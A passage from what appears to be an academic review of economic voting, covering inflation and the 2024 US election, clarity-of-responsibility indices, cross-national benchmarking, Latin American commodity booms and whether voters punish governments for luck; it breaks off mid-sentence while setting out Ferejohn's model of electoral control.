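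Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, found this bias in a survey of Americans the week before the 2024 election, when a Democrat was president. Republicans reported significantly higher inflation over the past year than Democrats did. People who reported higher inflation also thought worse of the government, but this could be because they already disliked the government.

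Duch and Stevenson try to remove the bias by comparing people with similar political views. In Australia, when they controlled only for a simple measure of left-right ideology, they estimated that the prime minister's party would lose 30 to 40 points if views of the economy worsened. The estimate fell to between 5 and 10 points when they also controlled for opinions of the candidates for prime minister or of specific policies. In most other countries, the extra controls made little difference.

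But controls for political attitudes can also remove part of the economy's effect on votes. If a recession makes some people give up their party loyalty and then vote against the government, the recession caused their votes. A comparison among people with the same loyalty would leave out this effect.

Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, offer another solution. They show whether people whose view of the economy worsens then change their vote, so a constant loyalty to one party cannot be mistaken for an effect of the economy. Mutz and Mansfield (2024) studied the 2020 and 2022 US elections in *Inflation in 2022 did not affect congressional voting, but abortion did*. They found that changes in people's views of the economy did not affect changes in their votes, despite severe inflation. They argue that scholars have misjudged the economy's role by comparing different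 people at a single moment.

Their result seriously challenges the survey evidence, but 2022 was a midterm election. Duch and Stevenson had already found almost no economic voting for the president's party in congressional elections, so a null result in 2022 does not show that the economy has no effect on votes in presidential elections. In other panels, people who came to think worse of the national economy tended to turn against the incumbent.

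### Inflation and the 2024 US election

Aytaç and colleagues used an experiment to get around the bias. They randomly assigned respondents to say how much prices had risen either before or after rating the Biden–Harris administration, so the two groups should have had similar politics. Average approval was 4.2 out of 10 among those asked about prices first and 4.7 among the rest.

The question had no effect on Republicans, 63 percent of whom gave the lowest possible rating even without being prompted to think about prices. Among Democrats, it cut the share giving the highest rating from 25 percent to 17 percent. The experiment shows that attention to inflation can lower a government's approval. But it measured approval rather than votes, and changed what people were thinking about rather than the prices they paid, so it can't be used to estimate how many votes the government lost to inflation.

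Other researchers compared prices with votes instead of relying on opinions. In *Donald Trump gained 2024 votes in areas where inflation was worse*, Petrova (2026) reports that the political scientist Patrick Flavin used estimates of family living costs in more than 3,000 counties. Where costs had risen by one standard deviation more than average, Trump gained only about 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points of extra vote share. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found an even weaker link in *An inflation puzzle of the 2024 election*. Kamala Harris's losses compared with Joe Biden's 2020 result were almost the same in the counties with the highest and lowest inflation.

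These results do not rule out a large national effect. If voters everywhere reacted to the same national inflation, Harris would have lost votes in every county, and the effect would not show up in a comparison between counties. This would fit Budi's finding that people vote more on the national economy than on their own finances. Voters may also have reacted to how high prices were rather than how fast they were still rising. Nguyen (2024) notes in *Incumbents are losing around the world, not just the U.S* that US inflation had fallen from a peak of 9.1 percent to 2.4 percent by the election, but people still thought prices were too high. Fair's measure captures some of this because it averages inflation over almost four years.

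Voters may respond more to changes in real wages (pay adjusted for inflation) than to inflation itself. In *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?*, Riaño and Trebbi (2026) studied US counties from 2021 to 2024 and found that falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than inflation did. Inflation was still associated with the presidential vote, but economic voting alone did not explain the association.

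Real wages also seem to matter in other countries. Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, examined 365 elections in 18 advanced economies since 1948. When inflation was 10 percentage points higher than expected, the vote share of extremist and populist parties rose by 15 percent, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 11.5 percent. The increase was largest when real wages fell.

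Inflation therefore probably reduced the Democrats' vote in 2024, but by how much is uncertain. Fair's equation gives the most direct estimate, but it relies on the same few elections as before.

### From votes back to policy

A large b shows that votes respond to economic outcomes, but not that governments produced them. To find out how many votes a government could earn by managing the economy better, a researcher also needs to know how much its policies affect growth:

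votes earned by better policy = effect of the policy on growth × b

Suppose b is 0.673. A government that can add two points to growth can then gain about 1.3 percentage points of the vote, while one that can add only 0.2 points can gain about 0.13. The coefficient is the same for both governments, but the first can gain ten times as much of the vote through good policy. If a world recession then takes three points off growth, each government loses 2 percentage points of the vote, which is 15 times the most the second government could gain by governing well.

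## Clarity of responsibility: whether voters can tell who is in charge

By the early 1990s, studies of single countries had shown that growth, inflation and unemployment affect a government's popularity, but studies that compared countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, tried to explain the discrepancy using 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies.

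Powell and Whitten argued that how many votes a government loses in a bad economy depends on its ideological image, its electoral base and the clarity of responsibility. Later researchers were most interested in clarity. According to *Divided We Fall*, Lewis-Beck had already suggested that coalitions lose fewer votes in a bad economy because responsibility is spread among the parties. Powell and Whitten extended this idea to other ways of dividing power.

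Suppose unemployment rises before an election. If one party has governed alone for four years, voters who blame the government know which party to vote against. But if four parties have governed together while their opponents blocked half of the budget, every politician can plausibly blame someone else.

### Scoring a government

Powell and Whitten's index combines five features. When a party is cohesive, meaning that its legislators vote together, voters can hold the whole party responsible for the result. Where the committee system lets opposition members chair legislative committees, they help to shape the laws and so share responsibility for them. A second chamber in which the opposition is strong can change or block the government's plans. A minority government needs votes from other parties to pass its laws, and a coalition divides responsibility among its members.

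The table applies a simplified version of the index to two governments, with one point for each feature that makes responsibility clear. New Zealand had a single-party Labour majority government and no second chamber. In Germany, the Social Democrats governed with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Opposition members chaired some committees in the Bundestag, the lower chamber, and states where the opposition shared power could hold up many laws in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber.

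| Feature | New Zealand, 1987–90 | Germany, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing parties' legislators vote together | 1 | 1 |
| Government members run the main committees | 1 | 0 |
| No second chamber where the opposition can block laws | 1 | 0 |
| Government has a majority | 1 | 1 |
| One party governs alone | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

The German government lost its majority when the Free Democrats left in November 2024, and its score fell to 1. The published index has finer gradations. The highest score in the data that *Divided We Fall* uses is 3.3.

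Powell and Whitten found that voters held governing parties responsible for the economy where clarity of responsibility was high, but not where it was low. *Divided We Fall* repeated the test on its 145 elections, using their division of countries into two groups. The high-clarity countries were Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, France, Greece, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand and Sweden. The low-clarity countries were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Higher unemployment reduced the vote for governments in the first group and had no significant effect in the second. Leaving out any one country did not change the basic results.

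The article also analyzed all the elections together, using each case's clarity score. Ireland, for example, scored 2.6 before its 1987 election, when unemployment was 16.8 percent. Each percentage point of unemployment reduced the Irish government's vote share by an estimated 0.56 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.87. By this estimate, the government, which lost 15.1 points in all, would have lost about 1.7 fewer if unemployment had been three points lower. If Ireland had scored 1.5 or less for clarity, the estimated effect would not have been statistically significant.

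Duch and Stevenson's survey estimates broadly fit this grouping. They find strong economic voting in countries such as Britain, Ireland and New Zealand, and weak economic voting in countries such as Italy and Belgium.

### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is 'Clarity of Responsibility' Important for Economic Voting?*, Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000) questioned whether clarity of responsibility has a robust effect on economic voting. They came close to replicating the original analysis, then tried other economic indicators, measures of the vote and model specifications, and added more recent elections. They came to doubt that there was solid evidence for the effect.

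The argument continued in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2003. Harvey Palmer and Whitten replied with *Questionable analyses with no theoretical innovation*, whose title sums up their two complaints. Their critics answered in *Seeing through the smoke and mirrors*. In a further note, *More Smoke, No Substance*, Royed and colleagues accused Palmer and Whitten of distracting readers from the main issue of whether the evidence was solid.

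Competent researchers could disagree this much partly because they had few elections to study and many reasonable ways to analyze them. A researcher who can choose among three economic indicators, three ways of classifying governments and three periods has 27 possible analyses. Even if clarity had no effect, one or two of them would on average produce a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level. If clarity had a modest effect, many of the 27 would fail to detect it. Duch and Stevenson, quoted in *Divided We Fall*, later reviewed the studies based on election results and called their evidence for clarity of responsibility "fragile."

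### Two groups or one

Most earlier studies of clarity of responsibility analyzed high-clarity and low-clarity countries separately. In *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017) identify this as a weakness, because splitting the sample leaves fewer cases in each analysis.

Separate analyses can also make two groups look more different than they are. Suppose a one-point fall in growth costs governments 0.5 points of the vote in high-clarity countries and 0.3 points in low-clarity countries, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. The first estimate is 2.5 times its standard error, so it is statistically significant. The second is only 1.5 times its standard error, so it is not. A researcher might then report that voters punish governments for the economy in one group and not in the other. But the difference between the estimates is 0.2, and

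standard error of the difference = √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28

The difference is smaller than its own standard error, so these data give little reason to think that the two groups differ.

*Divided We Fall* draws a similar inference about its main subject, divided oppositions. In its separate analysis of high-clarity countries, each point of unemployment reduces the government's vote share by an estimated 0.42 points if there is one opposition party, and by 0.67 points if there are four of equal size. Only the first estimate is statistically significant. The article treats this loss of significance as strong support for its argument that a divided opposition shields the government, although the estimated loss of votes grows as the opposition becomes more divided.

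Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck avoided the problem by analyzing many elections together. They built two indices, one for institutional rules and one for patterns of power. They found some signs that economic voting was stronger where responsibility was clear, but neither index significantly changed the effect of economic growth on the vote.

This result weakens the case that clarity matters but does not prove that it has no effect, because differences between groups are hard to measure. In the example above, combining the two groups would give an average effect with a standard error of 0.14, half that of the difference. Researchers would need four times as many elections to measure the difference as precisely as the average, and there may not be that many. The results also do not directly contradict each other, because Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck studied growth and *Divided We Fall* studied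 unemployment.

The index may also work less well outside the countries for which Powell and Whitten designed it. In *Economic Voting in Latin America*, Valdini and Lewis-Beck (2018) studied presidential elections in 18 countries. They found that institutions strongly affected economic voting, but that the usual European idea of clarity was not the best way to understand this effect. This may be because a president is one highly visible person, whom voters may blame for the economy even when a hostile congress has blocked the president's plans.

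### United and divided governments

Clarity of responsibility can change from one government to the next even when a country's constitution stays the same. Sweden belongs to the high-clarity group in Powell and Whitten's classification. Yet before the 1979 election, its government consisted of a single party that held 39 of the 349 seats in parliament and could pass nothing without other parties' votes.

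In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002) built an index of clarity of responsibility that combines long-term institutional factors with medium-term and short-term ones. They applied it to survey data from eight European countries over 16 years. Clarity varied substantially within countries as well as between them, and was strongly related to economic voting.

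They also found that clarity tended to be highest in majoritarian systems, which concentrate power in the winning party. Anyone designing a constitution therefore faces a dilemma, because sharing power among several parties gives more citizens a voice in government but makes it harder for voters to know which party to punish when things go wrong.

*Clarity of Responsibility* (Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci, 2013) separates institutional clarity from government clarity, which the original index combines. Institutional clarity depends on how far formal rules divide power, for example between two chambers, while government clarity depends on how cohesive the government is. The paper found that the government's cohesion affected how strongly people voted on its performance, and that the formal division of power mattered much less.

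The five-point score for New Zealand's Labour government is a weak measure of cohesion in this sense. Labour's legislators voted together, but its prime minister, David Lange, and its finance minister, Roger Douglas, fell out publicly over economic policy, and both had left those posts by the end of 1989. Voters could easily see that Labour was in charge, but they might reasonably have wondered which Labour policy they were judging.

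However, open conflict within a coalition can help voters. In *When Marriage Gets Hard*, Plescia and Kritzinger combined surveys with records of political events in 25 European countries and found that voters punished poor economic performance more when coalition partners were in conflict, because the conflict helped voters see what each party had done. When the partners shared responsibility for the poor performance, voters punished them all equally.

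This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters need a united government before they can hold it responsible. Perhaps unity matters most when voters are deciding whether to blame the government as a whole, while conflict helps them distinguish between its members. Germany's coalition broke up over economic policy in 2024 after months of public argument. At the February 2025 election, the Social Democrats lost about 9 percentage points of the vote, the Free Democrats about 7 and the Greens about 3. The losses were unequal, but voters may have had other reasons for leaving each party.

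In *The Distribution of Responsibility and the Economic Vote*, a chapter of their book, Duch and Stevenson propose that voters divide the blame for a bad economy according to each party's share of power, so parties with more administrative responsibility receive more of the economic vote. If a coalition loses 5 points because of a recession, a partner with 60 percent of the responsibility should lose 3 points and a partner with 40 percent should lose 2. To divide blame this way, voters would need at least a rough idea of how much power each party has.

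Party loyalty can also distort voters' judgment of who is responsible. Tilley and Hobolt (2011), in *Is the Government to Blame?*, used survey experiments to separate voters' ratings of performance from their views of who was responsible. Party loyalty had a pervasive influence on whom they held responsible and a somewhat weaker influence on how they rated performance. A loyal supporter may therefore agree that the economy is doing badly but insist that the government did not cause it, even in a country with a perfect score on the clarity of responsibility index.

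The evidence therefore supports only part of the original finding. Survey studies support the claim that voters react more strongly to the economy when they can tell who governs, especially when researchers measure the state of the government at the time rather than give each country a fixed label. There is much weaker evidence that formal institutions alone reduce the effect of growth on election results. Researchers who use the index to measure accountability should not assume that a move from 2 to 5 increases voters' power.

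### National and local responsibility

Powell and Whitten's five features all concern national politics, but many countries also divide power between national, regional and local governments. Anderson's *Economic Voting and Multilevel Governance* (2006) compared surveys from several countries and found that economic voting was weakest where this division was most prominent.

Voters in Canada might struggle to tell which level of government is responsible for a problem. The provinces run the hospitals, but the federal government pays part of the cost. When a patient waits a year for surgery, the province may blame low federal funding, and the federal government may blame the province for spending the money badly. Both may be partly right. Responsibility for the economy is no easier to assign, because both levels of government tax, borrow and spend, and a new factory may depend on a federal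 tax credit, a provincial power supply and a city permit.

*Electoral Accountability in a Federal System* (Gélineau and Bélanger 2005) compares federal and provincial elections in Canada. Federal governments did better when the national economy was strong, as the theory of economic voting predicts. But a province's own economy had little influence on how its government fared.

Provincial voters may have been unsure which government to blame, in which case provincial leaders had less to fear from managing the economy badly. Or voters may have known that a province has little control over its economy, since it cannot set interest rates and its prosperity may depend on the world price of oil or wheat. Under the selection account, voters who ignore the local economy for this reason are behaving sensibly. Researchers cannot tell from election results alone whether voters were confused or well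 informed.

Responsibility can be clear in a federation if each level of government has its own tasks. If the provinces alone paid for and ran the hospitals, and the federal government alone ran the army, voters could judge each government on its own work. Confusion arises mainly when both levels influence the same outcome. A country can therefore give its regions more power and make responsibility clearer, provided it transfers whole tasks along with the money to pay for them.

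### Firms and markets

Powell and Whitten's index covers only how power is divided among officeholders, not how much power they have in total. Later researchers measured this division more finely, but they did not add the firms, investors and other private actors that also shape the economy.

New Zealand's Labour government won re-election in August 1987. Two months later, stock markets crashed around the world, and New Zealand's fell especially far. The government's score was five both before and after the crash. In 1990, the same government sold the national telephone company to two American firms. Private owners now made many of the decisions about a service for which ministers had been answerable. The sale changed none of the five features, so the score stayed at five.

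International markets and European Union rules can also limit a national government's choices. A single party with a solid majority gets the highest clarity score however much they constrain it.

The selection account, which Duch and Stevenson develop in *The Economic Vote*, is broader than the index. It implies that voters should react less to the economy as private decisions affect it more, even if one party holds every public office.

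When people judge their own finances, they seem to make some distinction between what the government controls and what it doesn't. Changes in welfare payments, which governments set, affect party choice much more than changes in earnings, which depend largely on employers. But it is harder for voters to make this distinction with the national unemployment rate, because it reflects government policy, business decisions and events abroad together.

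## Whether voters punish governments for events beyond their control

Rising gasoline prices overshadowed the US presidential debate of October 1980 (Djankov, Nguyen and Yotzov 2020), and President Jimmy Carter lost the election a week later. Carter had not caused the revolution in Iran that set off the price rise, but US energy policy affected how badly it hurt American drivers. The election results don't show how many voters blamed Carter for the oil shock itself, which was bad luck, and how many blamed him for his handling of it.

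### How much weight growth deserves

Voters who follow the selection formula estimate the government's competence by multiplying unexpected growth by s, the share of growth's variance that comes from competence. If competence and outside shocks each have a variance of 1, s is 0.5. If the variance of outside shocks rises to 4, s falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. Growth two points below normal then lowers the estimate by 0.4 points instead of 1 point. If people vote according to these estimates, b falls by 60 percent.

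Discounting does not by itself lead to better choices. Suppose that competence and luck both follow bell curves, and that voters keep a government whenever growth suggests it is better than average. Then

share of correct judgments = ½ + arcsin(√s) ÷ π

where arcsin gives an angle in radians. Voters are right 75 percent of the time when s is 0.5, and 65 percent of the time when it is 0.2. Voters who had never heard of the formula and took growth at face value would do just as well, because low growth points to a below-average government whatever weight they give it.

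Discounting economic conditions that a government doesn't control helps only voters who have other evidence about the government, such as its record on hospitals, which a boom or slump might otherwise outweigh. Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco develop this point in *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the introduction to their book *The Volatility Curse* (2021). Where parties are weak and voters know little else about a government, voting on the economy may be rational even though the economy is a poor guide.

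Voters can do better if they can see some of the outside shocks. If the outside variance of 4 consists of 3 from a world shock that hits every country equally and 1 from luck confined to the voter's own country, a voter can remove the world shock entirely by subtracting average growth abroad. The best weight on relative growth is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the voter is again right 75 percent of the time. Comparing a government's results with those of similar countries is called benchmarking.

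Researchers have to measure growth abroad as well as domestic growth to tell whether voters are benchmarking or discounting all growth alike. Benchmarking voters give relative growth a weight of 0.5, and relative growth makes up two-fifths of the variance of total growth, so a researcher who measures only domestic growth finds a coefficient of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The researcher would find the same coefficient if voters gave all growth a weight of 0.2.

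### Comparing the country with others

Kayser and Peress (2012) observed in *Benchmarking across Borders* that voters often punish the government when their own economy shrinks, but much less often when many economies shrink together. They split growth and unemployment in a wide variety of democracies into domestic and international components. Voters rewarded governments whose growth exceeded the international component and punished those whose growth fell short of it. This relative growth had up to twice the effect of total national growth, and its effect exceeded that of the international component by even more.

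These ratios are roughly what the example above would lead one to expect if voters benchmark. But Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville (2021) disputed the evidence in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?*, and the dispute depends on some simple algebra. Let V be the incumbent's vote, G domestic growth and W international growth, and leave out the constant and the controls. A benchmarking model is

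V = p(G − W) + qW

Multiplying out the brackets gives

V = pG − pW + qW = pG + (q − p)W

So this is the same model as an ordinary regression of the vote on domestic and international growth. Both versions make the same predictions for any set of elections, but their coefficients measure different effects. In the first version, q is the effect of growth that the country shares with the rest of the world. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient on W is q − p, the effect of better growth abroad when growth at home stays the same.

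The table shows three kinds of voter who react equally strongly to a slump that affects only their own country. The last two columns give the incumbent's loss, in percentage points, when growth falls by three points.

| Voters | p | q | Coefficient on W (q − p) | Loss in a purely national slump | Loss in a world slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore other countries | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
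| Benchmark partly | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Benchmark fully | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

The coefficient on relative growth, p, is 0.6 in every row, even for voters who don't know how other countries are doing. A large and significant p is therefore not evidence of benchmarking. The evidence has to come from q, which is smaller than p if voters benchmark at all and zero if they benchmark fully.

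Researchers also have to test the difference between the estimates of p and q, as with high-clarity and low-clarity countries. Finding that p is statistically significant and q is not isn't enough. If the estimate of q is imprecise, the same data may be compatible with both full benchmarking and none.

Kayser and Peress defended their conclusion in a 2021 reply, *Benchmarking across Borders: An Update and Response*. The algebra shows how to read the coefficients, but researchers need data to estimate how much p and q differ. Domestic and international growth tend to move together, so their effects are hard to separate.

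Researchers also have to guess which countries voters compare their own with. If Danes compare Denmark with Sweden, but a researcher uses the average of all rich countries, W measures the voters' actual comparison with error. The estimate of q − p then moves toward zero, and real benchmarking may go undetected. Trying several comparison groups doesn't solve the problem, because one of them may seem to work by chance. Voters in rich democracies probably benchmark to some extent, but the evidence that they do so fully is weak.

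Few voters know the growth rate of the country next door, so Kayser and Peress tested how they could benchmark their own economy against others. They concluded that journalists do most of the benchmarking. Journalists may call 1 percent growth dismal when other countries are growing by 3 percent, and resilient when other countries are in recession. Readers who react to the tone of the coverage are then benchmarking without knowing it, and they depend on the press to choose a sensible comparison.

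Even perfect benchmarking removes only the shocks that countries share. If a foreign firm closes its plant in one country but not in another, or AI reduces hiring in one country first, the countries' relative growth changes. A voter who benchmarks would then credit one government and blame the other, although neither caused the change.

### Commodity booms in Latin America

Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela from 1974 to 1979, during an oil boom, and left office popular. A decade later he won again by promising a return to the good times, but the price of oil, which he could not set in either term, was now very low. Mass protests and two coup attempts followed, and he lost office before his term ended.

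In *Presidential success and the world economy* (2016), Campello and Zucco looked for this pattern across Latin America. They combined world commodity prices and US interest rates, neither of which Latin American presidents control, into an index of "good economic times." High commodity prices raise a country's export earnings, and low US interest rates lead investors to seek better returns abroad.

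Campello and Zucco classed ten of 18 countries, including Brazil, Ecuador and Peru, as highly exposed because they export commodities and rely on foreign capital. They compared these with the other eight, which include Mexico and several Central American countries. *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success* (Carlin and Hellwig 2019) later reproduced the main model, which covers 106 elections. Its coefficients imply that if a president or the president's preferred successor has a 50 percent chance of winning, a one-unit rise in the index increases that chance to about 73 percent in the exposed countries and about 53 percent in the others. The increase in the less exposed countries is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

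The comparison group, Mexico and Central America, strengthens the case. If incumbents across the region had done well in the 2000s for some unrelated reason, the index should have predicted results there too, but it did not.

But voters who reward a president for a commodity boom may still be discounting growth for outside shocks. A voter who sees only domestic growth and gives it a weight of 0.2 will still give the president a fifth of the credit. A better test is whether voters react less to growth in countries where outside shocks are larger. In *Representation in Volatile Economies*, Campello and Zucco report that the economic vote is about equally strong in developing and rich countries, even though growth reveals much less about a government's competence in developing ones. If voters followed the formula, the economic vote would be clearly weaker in developing countries.

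Monthly opinion polls show a similar pattern. Campello reports in Good Authority's *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck* that the index explains about 65 percent of the variation in Brazilian presidents' popularity between 1987 and 2013. Adding Brazil's own growth, employment, inflation and exchange rate explains little more. Some of this relationship may be coincidence, because commodity prices and popularity both change slowly and there were only a few booms and busts in those 26 years.

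A forecast is harder to dismiss than an explanation given afterward. In February 2014, Campello and Zucco used the index to predict that President Dilma Rousseff would win re-election that year, probably in a second round. She won the second round by about three points, after each of the three main candidates had led the polls at some stage of the campaign. Campello then predicted that Rousseff's support would fall in her second term, because commodity prices had dropped by about a quarter since 2011. Congress removed Rousseff from office in 2016, during a deep recession, although a corruption scandal also hurt her government.

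Journalists, like voters, found it hard to separate luck from merit. *The Economist* put Brazil's takeoff on its cover in 2009, and less than four years later asked on another cover whether Brazil had blown it. Both issues mentioned world conditions but focused on what Brazilians had done right or wrong.

Booms also make bad policy look good. In 2010 the *New York Times* praised a mayor in Peru for spending tax revenue on a new university with low fees. Six years later a Peruvian newspaper reported that the university had never opened. Keeping a budget in surplus also takes little skill when revenue is rising fast, as it was in Ecuador, where government revenue grew by seven percentage points of GDP between 2006 and 2010. Campello and Zucco admit that they, too, tend to see presidents who govern in good times as more competent.

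Lack of information does not seem to be the only reason voters hold governments responsible for the world economy. In survey experiments in Brazil and Ecuador, Campello and Zucco gave some respondents facts about their country's performance compared with others, or about the effect of oil and other commodity prices. Most people's views of the government did not change. The facts had a small effect on politically sophisticated respondents, and it may have been small because those people already had strong feelings about the leader.

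### How much control voters think a president has

Carlin and Hellwig agree that the world economy matters in Latin America, but they doubt that voters are so easily fooled. They argue that voters consider how much a president controls. Voters should therefore give a president who leaves more to markets less credit for a boom and less blame for a bust than one who visibly takes charge of the economy by regulating markets, spending heavily and protecting workers.

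To test this, they scored each country's policies over time from statist to market-oriented. They then studied presidents' approval ratings in 17 countries over 20 years. On average, a one-unit rise in the index of good times increased approval by 1.2 percentage points in the same quarter. Approval carries over from one quarter to the next, so a lasting one-unit rise would eventually add about 5.5 points:

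1.181 ÷ (1 − 0.784) = 5.5

where 0.784 is the share of approval that carries over. The effect was significantly weaker where policy was more market-oriented. It did not differ significantly between the exposed countries and the rest, contrary to what Campello and Zucco's account would predict.

This looks like discounting, since voters reacted less where presidents had less control. But a large state also passes more of a commodity boom on to its citizens through public jobs and benefits, so voters may have been more grateful where they received more. The analysis controls for growth in GDP per person, but that does not show who received the money. The evidence from elections is also weaker than the evidence from approval ratings. In the model that includes both explanations, the effect of policy is significant only at the 10 percent level, based on 85 elections.

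Even on Carlin and Hellwig's interpretation, voters in the statist countries gave presidents credit for world prices they had not set. A government with more control can make better use of a boom, so some of the credit may be fair. To find out how much, a researcher would have to compare governments that used a boom well with governments that used the same boom badly.

Campello and Zucco treated the part of growth that their index could not explain as merit, and found that it did not help presidents win re-election. Carlin and Hellwig object that this leftover growth also reflects entrepreneurs, court decisions and the terms of international loans. Much of this supposed merit is therefore another kind of luck, and voters may have been right to ignore it.

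In a review of *The Volatility Curse*, Cho (2022) argues that the line between exposed countries and the rest is unclear. Brazil counts as exposed although commodities make up only about 40 percent of its exports. Paraguay exports mostly commodities but does not count, because foreign interest rates hardly affect it. Carlin and Hellwig also found that the index significantly raised presidents' monthly popularity in Paraguay and the Dominican Republic, both in the comparison group.

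Chile is an exception within the exposed group. It depends on copper, but good times did not make its presidents more popular. Chile's fiscal rules require the government to save in booms so that it can spend in busts, and Cho notes that these rules have softened the effect of world shocks. Chilean voters therefore had less luck to discount.

### Sharks, droughts and storms

World prices affect a government's reputation partly through the government's own budget, so researchers have looked for events that politicians clearly did not cause. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and frightened tourists stayed away from the beaches. In a 2002 conference paper and later in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that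 November. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. They concluded that voters punish incumbents for almost any kind of hardship.

The finding that shark attacks reduced Wilson's vote in New Jersey is fragile. The state has only 21 counties, and the beach counties may have turned against him for other reasons. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall used every fatal shark attack in US history and county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. When they reanalyzed the New Jersey results using other reasonable methods, the effect was smaller and less certain.

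Fowler and Hall also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to states and elections without shark attacks. The method often produced effects as large as the one in 1916. Achen and Bartels defended their result in a reply, but one election in one state is weak evidence for a general claim about voters.

Natural disasters provide far more cases, and governments can respond to them. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, studied US elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006. Incumbents lost votes because of severe weather damage, but voters reacted much more strongly to how officials responded to it. When a president turned down a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them, which indicates that voters knew who had made the decision.

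Voters are less good at noticing disasters that a government prevents. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars of later damage. People know when they receive relief, but if new drains keep a town dry, its residents may never learn that it would have flooded.

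Politicians can lose votes after a storm even if voters do not blame them for the weather. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) explains why. Suppose that 60 percent of mayors have maintained their town's levees, that only 50 percent of challengers would do so, and that nobody can judge a levee until a storm tests it. Without a storm, voters re-elect every mayor, because a mayor is more likely than a challenger to maintain the levees. After a storm, they can see which levees failed, and they remove the 40 percent of mayors who neglected them. Storms reduce the re-election rate from 100 to 60 percent in this example, even though every voter behaves rationally.

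A link between outside shocks and votes does not prove that voters made a mistake, because voters may have learned something about the government from the shock.

### Choosing a convenient comparison

Laboratory experiments can rule out this kind of learning. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), Huber, Hill and Lenz had participants receive payments from an "allocator" and decide whether to keep or replace it. Some participants also won or lost money in a lottery unrelated to the allocator, and this influenced their decision. They failed to separate luck from merit, since the lottery could not have taught them anything about the allocator, although the stakes were much lower than in an election.

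Voters may also be biased toward a party they already like. Suppose a country's economy grows by 1 percent while one neighbor's grows by 3 percent and another's shrinks by 1 percent. The government's supporters can correctly say the country is two points ahead of one neighbor, and its opponents can correctly say it is two points behind the other. If each side always picks the comparison that suits it, growth will change few votes, and b will be small. A researcher might then conclude that voters are carefully discounting events beyond the government's control, when hardly anyone is judging the government on its results.

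In the four randomized experiments of Martin Bisgaard's *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (2019), partisans who received new facts about the economy corrected their beliefs about how it was doing, but then credited or blamed the government according to which party they supported. Choosing whom to blame differs somewhat from choosing a country for comparison, but both let people accept the facts without changing their minds about the government, and better economic statistics would not prevent either.

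### Where voters separate luck from merit best

Some of the best evidence that voters can discount events beyond a government's control comes from American states. *Representation in Volatile Economies* cites a study by Ebeid and Rodden, who found that a state's economy strongly influences its governor's success, except in states that rely on farming and natural resources, where it has little influence. A governor of Iowa does not set the price of corn, and voters there seem to allow for that. In South American countries whose economies also depend on world prices, however, voters reward and punish their presidents for those prices.

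The difference may be due to what else voters know. Americans can compare their state with the rest of the country through national news, and they can infer a good deal about a candidate for governor from the party label. Many Latin American voters have less information. Campello and Zucco report an average daily newspaper circulation of about 54 per 1,000 people in the region, compared with 289 in Britain. If voters get most of their comparisons from the press, as Kayser and Peress believe, those who see less news will make fewer of them. But the weak results of the experiments in Brazil and Ecuador suggest that more news alone would not eliminate the difference.

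Rich democracies also have the advantage of more stable economies, so luck is less likely to mislead their voters, regardless of how good those voters' judgment is. Campello and Zucco argue that even if Europeans credited their governments with everything that happened in the economy, they would still pick competent governments far more often than Latin Americans do. In the formula, s is higher in Europe, so a voter who ignores it makes fewer mistakes.

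Voters therefore separate luck from merit best when an official makes a visible decision, as with disaster aid, or when the press compares their economy with others that have suffered the same shock. They do this worst when a shock affects jobs, wages and public spending, because these changes look like the result of government policy. Most changes in a national economy affect voters this way. If governments lose some control over growth, b may therefore stay almost the same, as it seems to have done in the countries where world prices matter most.

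## Whether the threat of defeat changes what governments do

Even voters who often mistake luck for merit can influence a government, because politicians who want to stay in office have to consider how voters will react. Defeat rates and economic-vote coefficients do not measure this anticipation, so researchers have to study what officeholders do to see whether the threat of defeat works.

### A threshold for re-election

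Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out when an officeholder would find it worthwhile to make an effort. The model belongs to the sanctioning account. All politicians have the same abilities and preferences, so voters cannot gain by looking for a better one. Voters also ignore campaign promises, because nothing obliges a politician to keep them. Each term has four steps:

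1. Voters set a threshold K, the lowest result for which they will re-elect the incumbent.
2. The incumbent learns how favorable circumstances are, which the model expresses as a number θ.
3. The incumbent chooses how much effort, a, to make. Effort is costly.
4. Voters see only the result, a × θ. They re-elect the incumbent if it is at least K.

To reach the threshold, the incumbent needs an effort of K ÷ θ, and has no reason to do more. Even that much is worthwhile only if

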